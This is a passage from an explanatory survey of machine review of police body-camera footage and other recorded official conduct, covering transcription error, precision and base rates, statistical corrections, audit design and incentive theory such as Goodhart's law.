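# Machine analysis of recorded interactions as a tool for overseeing human institutions

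## Conduct recordings and how machines review them

A conduct recording is audio, video or a verbatim transcript of people doing their official work, such as footage from a police officer's body camera, the transcript of a parole hearing, or a bank's recording of its traders' phone calls. Institutions make far more of these than anyone watches or reads. New York police officers record nearly five million videos a year. In 2013 a federal court found the department's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and appointed a monitor to oversee reform. The monitor's team can review only a couple of thousand of those videos by hand, or roughly one in 2,500, according to a Vital City article by researchers who built software for the job. Machine review uses software to narrow this gap by transcribing or watching recordings and scoring what people did in them. The overseen party is the person or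 unit whose conduct is under review.

The gap is much the same elsewhere. In a year-long trial in London, 814 officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours. *From Weapons to Events* (2026) cites these figures to show why manual review cannot keep up. One person watching for 1,800 hours a year would need almost seven years to get through the footage. Even in Castle Shannon, Pennsylvania, where the police department has 14 officers, mandatory spot checks cover about 1% of the stored footage, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). The footage people do watch is rarely a fair sample, because a complaint, an arrest or a use of force prompts them to review it. If an officer broke a rule quietly and nobody complained, the video goes unwatched.

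### Other archives, and who wants them read

Policing has the largest archives of this kind, but other institutions keep them too. In a Stanford dissertation, Hong analysed the transcripts of 35,105 California parole hearings held between 2007 and 2019. Each transcript runs to several hundred pages, and the hearings produce almost no other structured data. The US Federal Reserve publishes verbatim transcripts of its rate-setting meetings after about five years. Education researchers film lessons, call centres record their calls, and financial rules in Europe and the United States require many firms to record the phone lines their staff trade on.

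People want these archives read for different reasons. A court wants to know whether an institution is obeying an order. *Monitor's Thirty-Second Report* (2026) summarises the NYPD Monitor's quarterly audits, which cover the lawfulness of stops, frisks and searches, the number of stops that officers fail to report, and whether supervisors catch the improper ones. Managers want to correct staff, and sometimes to praise them. Researchers look for patterns across thousands of encounters. Members of the public, and the lawyers who defend them, usually care about one encounter. MIT Technology Review described a Wisconsin case in which defence lawyers received 40 hours of police video before trial and ran it through a transcription tool, JusticeText. They found an investigator telling a witness that he did not want something on record, and the judge later dismissed the case.

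### One traffic stop, step by step

In a hypothetical stop, two officers pull over a driver with a broken tail light. One of them asks, "Mind if I check the trunk?" By the time the driver mumbles "I guess", the officer has already opened it. The officer finds nothing and lets the driver go with a warning. Both officers' cameras record the stop. The city wants to know whether its officers make it clear to drivers that they may refuse such a search, because a search based on consent is lawful only if the consent is voluntary. The clarity of the request is the construct, meaning the quality to be measured. The software will produce a score to represent it, and the score's validity is the degree to which it actually measures clarity.

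*Stanford Study of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how to turn video into a score. It is a court filing in which the monitor, Mylan Denerstein, submitted the work of a Stanford-affiliated team.

Analysts first match each recording to the official record of the event. New York has no mandatory identifier that ties a video to a stop report, so analysts there rely on the time stamp and the recording officer's ID. Officers documented 2,005 requests for consent to search in 2023, but the Stanford team had usable footage for 1,770 of them, spread over 3,695 videos. An analyst who starts from the reports will miss any search that the officer did not report, so finding those searches requires starting from the videos.

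Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. The usual measure of its quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. Suppose an officer says "Mind if I check the trunk?" and the software transcribes it as "Mine if I check the truck?" Two of the six words are wrong, so the error rate is 33%, about what the Stanford team measured on New York's automatic transcripts. Most readers would still guess what the officer said, but a program that searches for the word "mind" would not find it.

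The next step is diarization, or working out who spoke when. This is hard when two officers, a driver, a radio and passing traffic are on the same track. If the software attributes the driver's "I guess" to the officer, the driver appears never to have answered. Diarization in New York was so poor that the Stanford team trained separate models to pick out officers' speech. The team also could not reliably tell which of several civilians an officer was addressing, so it analyzed whole encounters rather than individual people.

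The software can then score the text, most simply by counting words and phrases such as "search", "consent" or "do you mind". Anyone can check such a count, but it ignores context. If a driver says "I don't consent to a search", the count includes both "consent" and "search", just as it would for a clear request to search.

A trained classifier learns from examples instead. Lawyers or judges label some hundreds or thousands of encounters, say as "clear request" or "unclear request", and the software learns which phrases go with which label. In its simplest form it sets x₁, x₂ and so on to 1 if a phrase is present and 0 if it is absent, and adds up the weights it has learned:

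s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

A second formula, p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β)), turns the sum into a probability, with α and β fitted on labelled encounters that the model did not train on. This allows calibration, which means that the model's probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred encounters a probability of 0.8, the lawyers should agree with it on about eighty.

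Large language models can be used in two other ways. The first is to train a pre-trained model further on labelled examples, as the Stanford team did with small models and the same examples as before. These models draw on what they learned from other text, so they depend less on exact phrases, but it is harder to inspect why they reach a result and to calibrate their probabilities. The second is to prompt a general model with a plain-language definition and have it apply that definition. Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (2026) did this in *OmniEye* with the police department of Rochester, New York. Their system cuts each recording into 30-second windows, gives a multimodal model the sound and one image per second, and prompts it to sort the window into one of three categories, from "Boring" to "Must absolutely watch". The model also returns a description, a transcript and a score for how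 unusual the window is.

A transcript of the invented stop would not show that the officer opened the trunk before the driver replied, so the images matter. *Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rarely describe aloud what everyone present can see. Its method ignores speech and labels 10-second windows of video by setting and by how much the camera moves. But in almost a fifth of the labelled windows, darkness, blur or a blocked lens left too little visible to tell where the officer was.

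In the last step, analysts average the scores by officer, by unit, or by the race of the civilian, because a single score does little to answer the city's question. These averages are hard to compare because officers on a night shift in one precinct face different situations from officers on a day shift in another. An analyst who compares groups has to adjust for such differences, as the Stanford team did for local crime rates and other factors.

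### Finding, counting and rating

People use the resulting scores to find single incidents, estimate how common something is, and rate individuals. These uses need different evidence, and a tool that works well for one may be useless for another. A table of invented counts illustrates this. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 videos, and in 300 of them an officer carries out a search without reporting it.

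| | Unreported search | No unreported search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine flags the video | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |
| Machine does not flag it | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all recordings that contain the conduct, here 3%. Recall is the share of recordings with the conduct that the machine flags, here 210 of 300, or 70%. Precision is the share of flagged recordings that contain the conduct, here 210 of 1,000, or 21%. Accuracy is a poor guide when the conduct is rare. This machine classifies 91% of the recordings correctly, while one that never flagged anything would classify 97% correctly.

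Precision also depends on where the machine is working. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent videos that the machine flags (790 of 9,700, or about 8%). Then:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

If the base rate is 30% and r and f stay the same, precision rises from 21% to 79%. A vendor who tests a product on videos in which misconduct is common will therefore report a higher precision than the product would achieve on an ordinary archive.

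A precision of 21% may be good enough for finding incidents. In a targeted audit, humans review the recordings that a model ranks as most likely to contain a problem. Reviewers who watch 1,000 flagged videos would find 210 unreported searches, compared with about 30 in a random audit of the same size. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time, provided that a human watches the video before anyone acts on the flag.

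The 90 missed cases are the other drawback, and a reason to use the machine to decide which footage to review first rather than which to discard. Keita and colleagues had two people label the same 500 windows from Rochester. The more inclusive of the two marked 90 windows as high priority. Of the 25 windows that the model scored as most unusual, 60% were on her high-priority list, against 18% of all 500, so the ranking helped. But 42 of her 90 high-priority windows were in the "Boring" category, and a reviewer who skipped that category would have missed them.

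A targeted audit alone is nearly useless for estimating how common unreported searches are. The machine flagged 10% of the archive and 21% of its flags were right, but the true rate is 3%. A random audit of 1,000 videos gives an unbiased estimate, within about one percentage point. Analysts can also correct the machine's count. The base rate is (q − f) / (r − f), where q is the share of videos the machine flags, r is the share of unreported searches it catches, and f is its false-alarm rate. This gives the right answer here, but it is sensitive to small errors in f. If analysts take f to be 9% when it is really 8.1%, the estimate drops from 3% to 1.6%. To learn r and f, humans also have to check a random sample that includes videos the machine didn't flag. Random audits therefore remain necessary, as the Stanford researchers accept in Vital City.

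Rating individuals is the most demanding use of the data. If 8% of a unit's searches go unreported, an officer with 20 searches who is no worse than the rest still has about a one-in-five chance of showing three or more unreported searches by luck alone. That is a rate of at least 15%, nearly twice the unit's. Machine errors add to the problem and may affect some officers more than others. For example, a speech recogniser that mishears one officer's accent will cause errors in that officer's ratings month after month. Averaging over more videos reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct these uneven errors.

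### Truleo and TrustStat

Truleo, a commercial product sold to police departments since 2021, analyses only sound and language. According to the company's account in Police Magazine, officers upload their footage as usual, and the software extracts the audio, transcribes it and runs language models over the text. It detects events such as a frisk or the reading of a suspect's rights, labels what it finds and calculates a professionalism score. Popular Science's *Police are paying for AI to analyze body cam audio for 'professionalism'* lists "explanation", "directed profanity" and "threat" among the labels. Supervisors choose which keywords and events trigger an alert, then review the footage. Axios' *New AI tool instantly analyzes police bodycam footage* (2023) reported that officers who stay polite with someone who refuses a command get an email of praise. Randomised trials have since tested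 whether any of this changes how officers behave.

TrustStat, from the Dallas company Polis Solutions, also analyses video. According to *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (2026), it combines language processing with computer vision to rate officers on procedural justice, the idea that people judge authorities by how fairly those authorities treat them. The ratings cover neutrality, participation, trust and respect. The National Policing Institute (2025), a nonprofit that helped validate the software, now offers agencies services built on it, and says these account for the difficulty of the incident and the citizen's behaviour when assessing officers. If this adjustment works, it would partly solve the comparability problem, but it requires the software to assess the citizen's behaviour as well as the officer's.

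In both cases the output goes to the police. Truleo keeps each department's data separate, so nobody can compare departments. When MIT Technology Review asked whether the public hears about incidents that the software finds, Truleo's co-founder Anthony Tassone replied that the company has "no idea what happens downstream". *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo by legal scholars, argues that the product is unlikely to reach its potential while police alone control the footage. It proposes that the law treat the footage as "civic data" that belongs to the public, which would let researchers and oversight bodies run their own reviews.

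## What measurement theory and incentive theory predict

Before buying a system, an institution can use simple arithmetic to predict many of the ways machine review can mislead. Other problems depend on how people respond to being scored, which economists were modelling decades before the software existed.

### Why most flags for rare conduct are wrong

The precision formula in the previous section divides the correct flags by all the flags. Medical statisticians write it with specificity, s, which is the share of recordings without the conduct that the machine correctly leaves alone, and they call recall "sensitivity". The false-alarm rate is then 1 − s, and with base rate b and recall r the formula becomes:

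precision = rb / [rb + (1 − s)(1 − b)]

Suppose officers use a slur in 1% of 10,000 recordings, and the machine has 90% recall and 90% specificity. It catches 90 of the 100 real cases and also flags 990 of the 9,900 other recordings. Only 90 of its 1,080 flags, or about 8%, are correct. Perfect recall would raise that to 9%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise it to 48%. Anyone buying software to find rare misconduct should therefore ask first for its specificity, to one decimal place.

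Error rates that differ between groups also bias comparisons between those groups. Suppose officers in two precincts speak disrespectfully in 10% of their stops, and the machine's recall is 80% in both. Its specificity is 95% in the first precinct but 90% in the second, perhaps because the software misclassifies local slang as hostility. The machine flags 8% + 4.5% = 12.5% of stops in the first precinct and 8% + 9% = 17% in the second. The second precinct's rate is about a third higher, though its officers behave no differently. A larger sample would make this false gap more statistically significant.

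### Correcting the machine's count

Epidemiologists call the correction in the previous section, (q − f) / (r − f), the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. The share of recordings flagged is q, and the false-alarm rate, 1 − s, is f. The estimator removes the false gap when analysts use each precinct's own error rates, since (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5) and (17 − 10) / (80 − 10) both come to 10%. But if they use the average false-alarm rate of 7.5% for both precincts, they get 6.9% and 13.1%, a gap of 6.2 points, which is wider than the raw gap of 4.5.

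Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data when one language model graded two others on biology questions. The first model was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than the second. The raw grades put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was close to guessing on the first model's answers, where r − f was 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the second. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points.

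That width comes from dividing by r − f, which magnifies every error in the inputs when the machine is weak. Even a good test can give an imprecise estimate if it was validated on too few people. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) corrects the result of an HIV survey in which 5.3% of pregnant participants tested positive. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data could not rule out zero. Most of the uncertainty arose because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. Likewise, when misconduct is rare, a validation set needs a large number of recordings that contain none.

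Low recall causes large undercounts. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a model that reviewed AI agents handling transactions and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a reviewer reports defects in 10% of cases, the true figure could be 29% to 56%, though the paper offers this range only as an order-of-magnitude estimate. In one batch the reviewer flagged nothing, and no formula can correct a count of zero.

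In simulations, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found that the estimator stayed nearly unbiased when the base rate differed between the validation data and the data of interest. A city could therefore use error rates measured in another city with more misconduct, provided the machine made errors at the same rates in both. Analysts often assume this without testing it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to compare reviews of scientific papers. It applied error rates measured on pairs that included AI reviews to pairs written entirely by humans, and called this "plausible but untested".

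### Correcting with a random sample

Analysts can avoid borrowed error rates altogether by having humans label a random sample of the archive itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take the machine's average over the whole archive and subtract its average error in the sample:

estimate = (mean machine score, all recordings) − (mean of machine score minus human label, sample)

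In the previous section's invented archive, the machine flagged 10% of the videos, while the true rate was 3%. A random sample of 1,000 videos would contain about 79 false alarms and 9 misses, so the machine overestimates the rate by about 7 percentage points. Subtracting this error from 10% gives the correct rate of 3%. This corrected estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the machine is, as long as the sample comes from the same archive and the machine was not trained on it.

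An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. If that archive were very large, 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of error of about ±1.1 points, while the corrected machine average would give ±1.8, so the city would do better to ignore the software. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the machine's predictions less weight when they are poor. That reduces the margin to ±1.0, about the same improvement as adding 140 human reviews. The gain is much larger when the conduct is common and the machine is accurate. With a base rate of 30%, and recall and specificity of 95%, the machine plus 1,000 labels gives a more precise estimate than 4,000 labels alone.

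Often the question involves more than an average, such as whether respect varies with a driver's race after adjusting for the time and place of the stop. *Design-based supervised learning* extends the same idea to regressions of this kind. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give every document a corrected score:

corrected score = g + (R / π)(Y − g)

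Here Y is the expert's label, and g is a prediction of Y based on the machine's label and other information. R is 1 if an expert labelled the document and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the document was sent to an expert. Analysts then run the regression on the corrected scores. They must know π for every document, and π can never be zero.

Skipping this step can make estimates unreliable even when the machine's labels are mostly accurate. In one of the team's simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a real set of texts about misinformation, where the model was 78% accurate, the uncorrected intervals for a simple prevalence estimate almost never contained the true value. Intervals corrected with 100 expert labels contained it 96% of the time.

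Both methods treat the human labels as correct, so if the lawyers who label consent requests are too lenient, the corrected estimate will be too lenient by the same amount. Both methods correct totals and comparisons but not errors in the scores of individual recordings, so they don't help an officer who objects to the score for a particular stop.

### Targeted audits and missing recordings

In a purely targeted audit, π is zero for every recording below the cut-off, so the audit cannot show how common the conduct is. The US tax authority deals with this by running two audit programmes, which Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) describe in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. One audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. The other audits suspicious returns to collect money, and the authority leaves its results out of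 that estimate. When the researchers simulated auditing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment, their population estimates were substantially biased. Adding even a small number of random audits greatly reduced the bias.

One audit can both find cases and estimate the base rate if every recording has a known chance of review. Suppose reviewers in the invented archive watch 500 of the 1,000 flagged videos and 500 of the 9,000 unflagged ones. They should find about 105 unreported searches among the flagged videos and 5 among the rest. Each case found in a flagged video represents 2 cases in the archive, and each one found in an unflagged video represents 18, so the estimate is 210 + 90 = 300, the true total. The reviewers find 110 cases, while a random audit of the same size would find about 30, and their estimate of the base rate is slightly more precise than the random audit's.

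More elaborate designs are more likely to select recordings for human review when the machine is less certain about them, again with known probabilities. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that this can make estimates noisier if the machine's uncertainty scores are poor, and recommends mixing in some uniform sampling. If a recording with a tiny chance of review is selected, it also gets a very large weight, so one surprising case can move the whole estimate.

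None of these designs covers unrecorded encounters. Suppose 10% of stops have no footage, and reviewers find a violation in 5% of the rest. The true rate could be anywhere from 4.5%, if all the unrecorded stops were lawful, to 14.5%, if none were. Analysts can narrow this range if they know why footage is missing. In the HIV survey, 8% of participants refused the test, and Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to people who had taken it and resembled the refusers in age, education and other traits. This method works when the recorded traits account for the refusals, but it fails if an officer turns off the camera because of what he is about to do.

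A subtler version of the problem arises when every stop is on video but officers stop some people too readily, as the invented figures below illustrate.

| | White civilians | Minority civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People officers see | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops for serious conduct | 20 | 20 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 4 | 6 |
| Stops on slight grounds | 0 | 80 |
| Uses of force in those stops | 0 | 4 |
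| Force per recorded stop | 20% | 10% |
| Force per person seen | 0.4% | 1.0% |

Among civilians whom officers see, minority civilians are two and a half times as likely as others to experience force. Yet a perfectly accurate machine watching every stop would record half as much force per stop against minority civilians as against other civilians, because officers stop them more often and the extra stops are mostly uneventful.

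Knox, Lowe and Mummolo drew attention to this bias in 2020. Zhao, Keele and colleagues express the correction as a multiplication in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020). The ratio of force in recorded stops (here 0.5) times the over-representation of minorities among stops compared with encounters (here 5) gives 2.5. They applied this method to New York's stop records and concluded that ignoring the missing encounters may understate the racial disparity in force by a factor of ten or more. That number is much less certain than the reasoning behind it, because nobody records whom officers see and leave alone, so the researchers had to substitute population and survey data.

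### Rewarding one task out of two

The discussion so far has assumed that people act the same whether or not anyone scores their conduct. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask what happens when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Their leading example is paying teachers according to their students' test results. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

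In a police version of the model, an officer called to a quarrel between neighbours can put effort into speaking politely, which software scores, and into working out what the quarrel is about, which it doesn't. The value to the public in this example is t₁ × t₂, where t₁ and t₂ are the effort on each task, so neither is any use without the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus, say ten units here. An officer on a fixed wage doesn't mind how those units are divided and is willing to follow the department's preference. Five units on each task gives the highest value, 25.

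Now suppose the department pays a bonus for politeness. Effort spent understanding the quarrel earns nothing, so the officer shifts all effort to politeness. Even if the bonus raises total effort to twelve units, the value is 12 × 0 = 0. In this model a fixed wage is best even if the politeness score is perfect, because the damage comes from neglecting the task that nobody measures.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the two tasks competing for the same effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus when they compete less fiercely:

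α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder further effort on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. σ² is the noise in the score, and ρ is the worker's dislike of risk. The bonus should shrink, possibly below zero, when C₁₂ is positive and the tasks compete, and grow when C₁₂ is negative and they help each other. A polite officer may well get a clearer story from the neighbours, in which case rewarding politeness would improve both tasks. The model does not determine whether the tasks compete or help each other in police work.

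In one of the paper's examples, a customer could reward a home-repair contractor for finishing on time, but nobody could measure some other qualities, including courtesy. Software that scores courtesy makes one of those qualities measurable. Others remain unmeasured, such as whether an officer's judgement was sound, and the model predicts that officers will put less effort into those if the courtesy score carries a reward.

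### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

The social scientist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. *Campbell's Law* recounts one of his examples, in which a city judges its police by the proportion of crimes they solve. Officers then fail to record some complaints, or record them only after solving the case, which raises the proportion by leaving unsolved crimes out of the count.

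Goodhart's law is narrower and more statistical. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Suppose officers who explain the reason for a stop also tend to treat drivers well. Software trained on old footage can use explanations as a sign of respect. Once officers know that explanations raise their scores, rude officers can recite one too, and the score becomes a less valid measure of respect. A validation study on footage from before the system was introduced would not detect this.

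Neither law specifies how quickly an indicator loses validity. An indicator might decay in a month or remain useful for decades, and a score that has lost some validity may still be better than no information. Case evidence is needed to show how overseen parties have actually gamed their records.

### When watching an expert makes decisions worse

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, describes a different danger, which can arise without a bonus or a numerical score. He shows that when experts care about looking able, letting their employer see their decisions as well as the outcomes can do harm.

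His numerical example can be restated with police officers deciding whether to intervene in a disturbance. Half of all disturbances are real emergencies, and half of the officers are able. Able officers' hunches are always right in an emergency, but only half the time when there is none. Other officers' hunches are right half the time in both cases. Nobody knows which officers are able, including the officers themselves.

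Suppose first that the supervisor sees only whether the decision proved right. Officers then do best by following their hunches. Able officers are right 3/4 of the time and the others 1/2 of the time, so 5/8 of all decisions are right. A right decision raises the supervisor's estimate of the probability that the officer is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3.

In the next case, supervisors also see what the officer did. If officers kept following their hunches, staying out of a real emergency would prove that an officer was not able, since able officers never miss one. Intervening in a real emergency would raise the estimated chance that the officer is able to 2/3. When there was no emergency, either choice would leave it at 1/2. Intervening is therefore never worse for an officer's reputation and sometimes better, so all officers intervene every time, whatever their hunches.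 Their decisions are right only half the time, and supervisors learn nothing about who is able because everyone behaves alike.

This depends on ability showing up mainly in one kind of case. If able officers could also recognise a false alarm at least three-quarters of the time, it would again be in their interest to follow their hunches, and seeing the decision would help supervisors judge them. Prat also finds that the more often employers see results, the more safely they can watch decisions, because fear of visible failure discourages conformity. He infers that institutions should avoid revealing a decision before its consequences are known. Body-camera footage does roughly the opposite, since it shows in detail what an officer did and often ends before anyone could know whether it was right.

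Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency* that seeing results can also leave the employer worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Missing an emergency and intervening needlessly, for example, clearly do different amounts of harm. An expert who wants to be right as often as possible will favour the likelier answer, even when a rare error would be disastrous.

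### Private feedback, secret criteria and random checks

A fair objection is that these models assume stronger incentives, and more knowledge of what is measured, than most machine review involves. An officer who gets an email of praise, for example, has no bonus at stake and may not know what the software counts. The objection is strongest against the multitask model. It is weaker against Prat's, in which concern for reputation is enough to change behavior even if nobody knows the scoring formula.

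Private feedback, which only the officer sees, should do little harm in either model. Without a reward, Holmstrom and Milgrom's worker is willing to divide effort as the employer prefers, so the employer can use feedback to communicate that preference. Feedback could still crowd out other work if it covers only politeness and officers conclude that nothing else matters. In Prat's model, feedback that no supervisor sees cannot affect an officer's reputation, so it gives the officer no reason to conform. But keeping feedback private is difficult. Prat points out that once a worker has made a decision, the employer always gains from looking at it, so officers may reasonably doubt a promise that nobody will use their scores in the next promotion decision.

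Secret criteria work by making it risky to concentrate on one task. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker who knows which of two tasks is easier but not which will earn more. A worker who dislikes risk hedges by doing some of both. Workers therefore bear extra risk, for which an employer would normally have to pay them. Secrecy cannot stop workers from neglecting a task that the employer cannot measure, and it may not last, since officers can tell each other what triggered an alert. It also does little about the conformity in Prat's model, because his experts do what an able person would probably do, which they can guess without seeing any criteria.

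Random checks deter misconduct only if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds what the officer gains. If supervisors review 1% of footage, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain. Spreading a few checks evenly may therefore deter nobody. Lazear (2004) argues in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* that a tax authority with few auditors may do better to announce which items it will check, and at least deter cheating on those. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* that intermittent bursts of intense surveillance can be the best policy for policing, and they find support for this in Belgian traffic data. Suppose a department can check 5% of shifts, but officers change their behaviour only when the chance of a check reaches 20%. Checking everyone at 5% would deter nobody, but checking a quarter of the units at 20%,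 and telling them so, would deter misconduct in those units.

Machine review removes much of this scarcity by scanning everything, but only for conduct the software can detect. A human who watches a whole, randomly chosen encounter can judge both politeness and how the quarrel was handled. In multitask terms, random human checks give some weight to work that would otherwise go unmeasured, which is a reason to keep them even when the machine's scores are good.

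### Predictions that data can test

A rise in machine scores after a department adopts machine review fits almost every theory here. Officers may have improved, learned phrases that the software scores highly, or stopped recording their worst encounters. Researchers can tell these explanations apart by having people rate encounters from before and after the change without knowing when each took place. If Goodhart's law applies, the machine's scores will rise more than the human ratings, and the two will agree less than before.

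The multitask model predicts losses in unscored work, such as the time officers spend resolving a dispute, mainly where scores affect pay, promotion or discipline. A trial of private feedback that found no such losses would therefore not count against the model. A better test would compare officers who receive private feedback with officers whose supervisors also act on the scores. If unscored work did not differ between the two groups, even with large rewards at stake, the tasks probably do not compete for officers' effort as the model assumes.

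Campbell's law suggests that the share of encounters without footage will rise once scores have consequences, especially in situations that usually score badly. To test whether people are avoiding being recorded, researchers need a count of encounters that does not depend on the cameras, such as emergency dispatch logs.

Prat's model predicts that experts will sound more alike once outsiders can see their deliberations. The effect should be largest among people who have yet to build a reputation, and smaller where results become visible quickly. Researchers can test this on committees that began publishing their transcripts, the best-known of which are at central banks.

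## Validation studies: how closely machine ratings match human judgement

A validation study compares human and machine judgements of the same recordings. These studies provide the error rates needed for the correction formulas in the previous section, and sometimes they show that a score is too inaccurate to be worth correcting. Machines are most accurate at transcribing someone who speaks close to the microphone. They are less accurate at identifying what people are doing on camera, and least accurate at rating qualities such as respect, on which human raters may disagree with each other.

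### Words and who said them

Field, Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Speech Processing Pipelines for Police Accountability*, tested speech recognisers on vehicle stops by one police department. They had hand-made transcripts of 1,040 stops and used most of them for training. The test set contained about 32 minutes of speech from 20 stops, each made by a different officer whose voice was not in the training data. The best recogniser, the largest version of OpenAI's Whisper, had an average word error rate of 30% as released and 18% after further training on police stops, but error rates differed greatly between speakers.

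| Speaker | Whisper as released | After training on police stops |
|---|---|---|
| White officers | 22.7% | 12.5% |
| Black officers | 19.4% | 13.1% |
| White drivers and passengers | 75.1% | 49.1% |
| Black drivers and passengers | 66.5% | 43.6% |

Drivers and passengers are farther from the camera than officers and say little, in short bursts. Even the human transcribers often marked this speech as unintelligible. Field and colleagues see an advantage in this, since software could monitor officers while exposing less of what the public says. But reviewers often can't judge an officer's conduct without the other person's reply. In the trunk search described earlier, the driver's mumbled "I guess" is the kind of speech the recogniser loses, so a department could check how clearly its officers ask for consent but not whether drivers give it.

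The study found no statistically significant difference in error by race or gender, although earlier research on speech recognition had found such gaps. With 20 stops, one noisy video can move a whole group's average, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Which group had more errors also depended on the software, so a department that finds equal error rates in one product can't assume another will have them. Before the extra training, Wav2Vec2 made more errors transcribing Black officers than white officers (42% against 33%), while Whisper made slightly fewer.

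A transcript with a low error rate can still contain damaging mistakes. Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, in *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, ran a version of Whisper on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester who speak Punjabi English. The error rate was 10.3%, and about 60% of the errors were wrong words rather than missing or added ones. Roughly a third of the wrong words, or about one in fifty of all words, changed the meaning of the sentence but still made sense in it, so someone proofreading the transcript without the audio would have no reason to doubt them. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether Whisper transcribes this accent less accurately than others. Its recordings, each with a single voice, were also much easier to transcribe than police footage.

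Whisper sometimes produces whole sentences that nobody said. In one of Field and colleagues' clips, a speaker says something unintelligible followed by "expired like la– December", which Whisper transcribed as "The fire started in December." Extra training on police stops fixed that line but not another, where the human transcriber could make out nothing and Whisper produced a remark about bad traffic. The researchers warn that this training makes invented sentences harder to spot, because they then resemble things people say at police stops.

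All these error rates apply only when a person has already marked who is speaking and when. When Field and colleagues' software had to find the officer's speech by itself, the error rate on that speech rose from 13% to 32%. Three-quarters of these errors were missing or added words, as one would expect if the software skipped some of the officer's speech and included other people's. Second officers caused particular trouble because they can sound as distant as a driver on the first officer's camera.

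Later studies found the same weakness. *AI vs. human transcription* compared machine transcripts of 176 body-camera videos with versions that people had corrected. The machine transcripts captured much of the wording but were noticeably less accurate about who was speaking, especially when several people spoke. According to the study, such transcripts are suitable for searching an archive but not for deciding who said what. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (Srbinovska, Srbinovska and colleagues, 2025) found that software for separating voices began to confuse speakers in recordings longer than about half an hour. In Rochester, where the study was done, the average recording lasts an hour and a half. The study's transcripts of chaotic scenes also repeated phrases and left out important details.

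Models released in 2026 transcribe speech far more accurately. *From Weapons to Events* tested four systems on 27 British police recordings and found word error rates between 5.7% and 13.7%. However, people produced the reference transcripts by correcting Whisper output, which may understate the error rates of systems that resemble Whisper. Speaker identification has not improved as much. The best system assigned 28% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker or to none, and the worst 48%, even though the only options were officer, member of the public and other. A transcript with nearly every word right can therefore still attribute a suspect's threat to an officer.

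### Counting words with a poor transcript

Some questions need only totals, such as how often officers in each district mention a burglary. In *Conducting Reliable Keyword Estimation with Unreliable ASR in Police Audio Data*, Molloy, Miller and colleagues (2026) asked whether bad transcripts could still provide accurate totals. They used 25,893 police radio messages from Baltimore, all with human transcripts. Whisper, a speech recognition model, had an error rate of 48%, and a newer version had an error rate of 60%. The errors were concentrated on police terms. Officers use codes such as "10-31" for a crime in progress, and Whisper undercounted "10", "4" and "9", along with "adam", which stands for the letter A.

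The researchers treated a fifth of the messages as if only those had human transcripts, and applied the random-sample correction from the previous section. They checked the estimated frequencies of 259 police keywords. They counted an estimate as reliable if its 95% confidence interval contained the true frequency about 95% of the time.

| Transcripts used | Share of police keywords with reliable intervals |
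|---|---|
| Human sample only | 27.2% |
| Machine only | 43.0% |
| Machine, corrected with the human sample | 56.2% |

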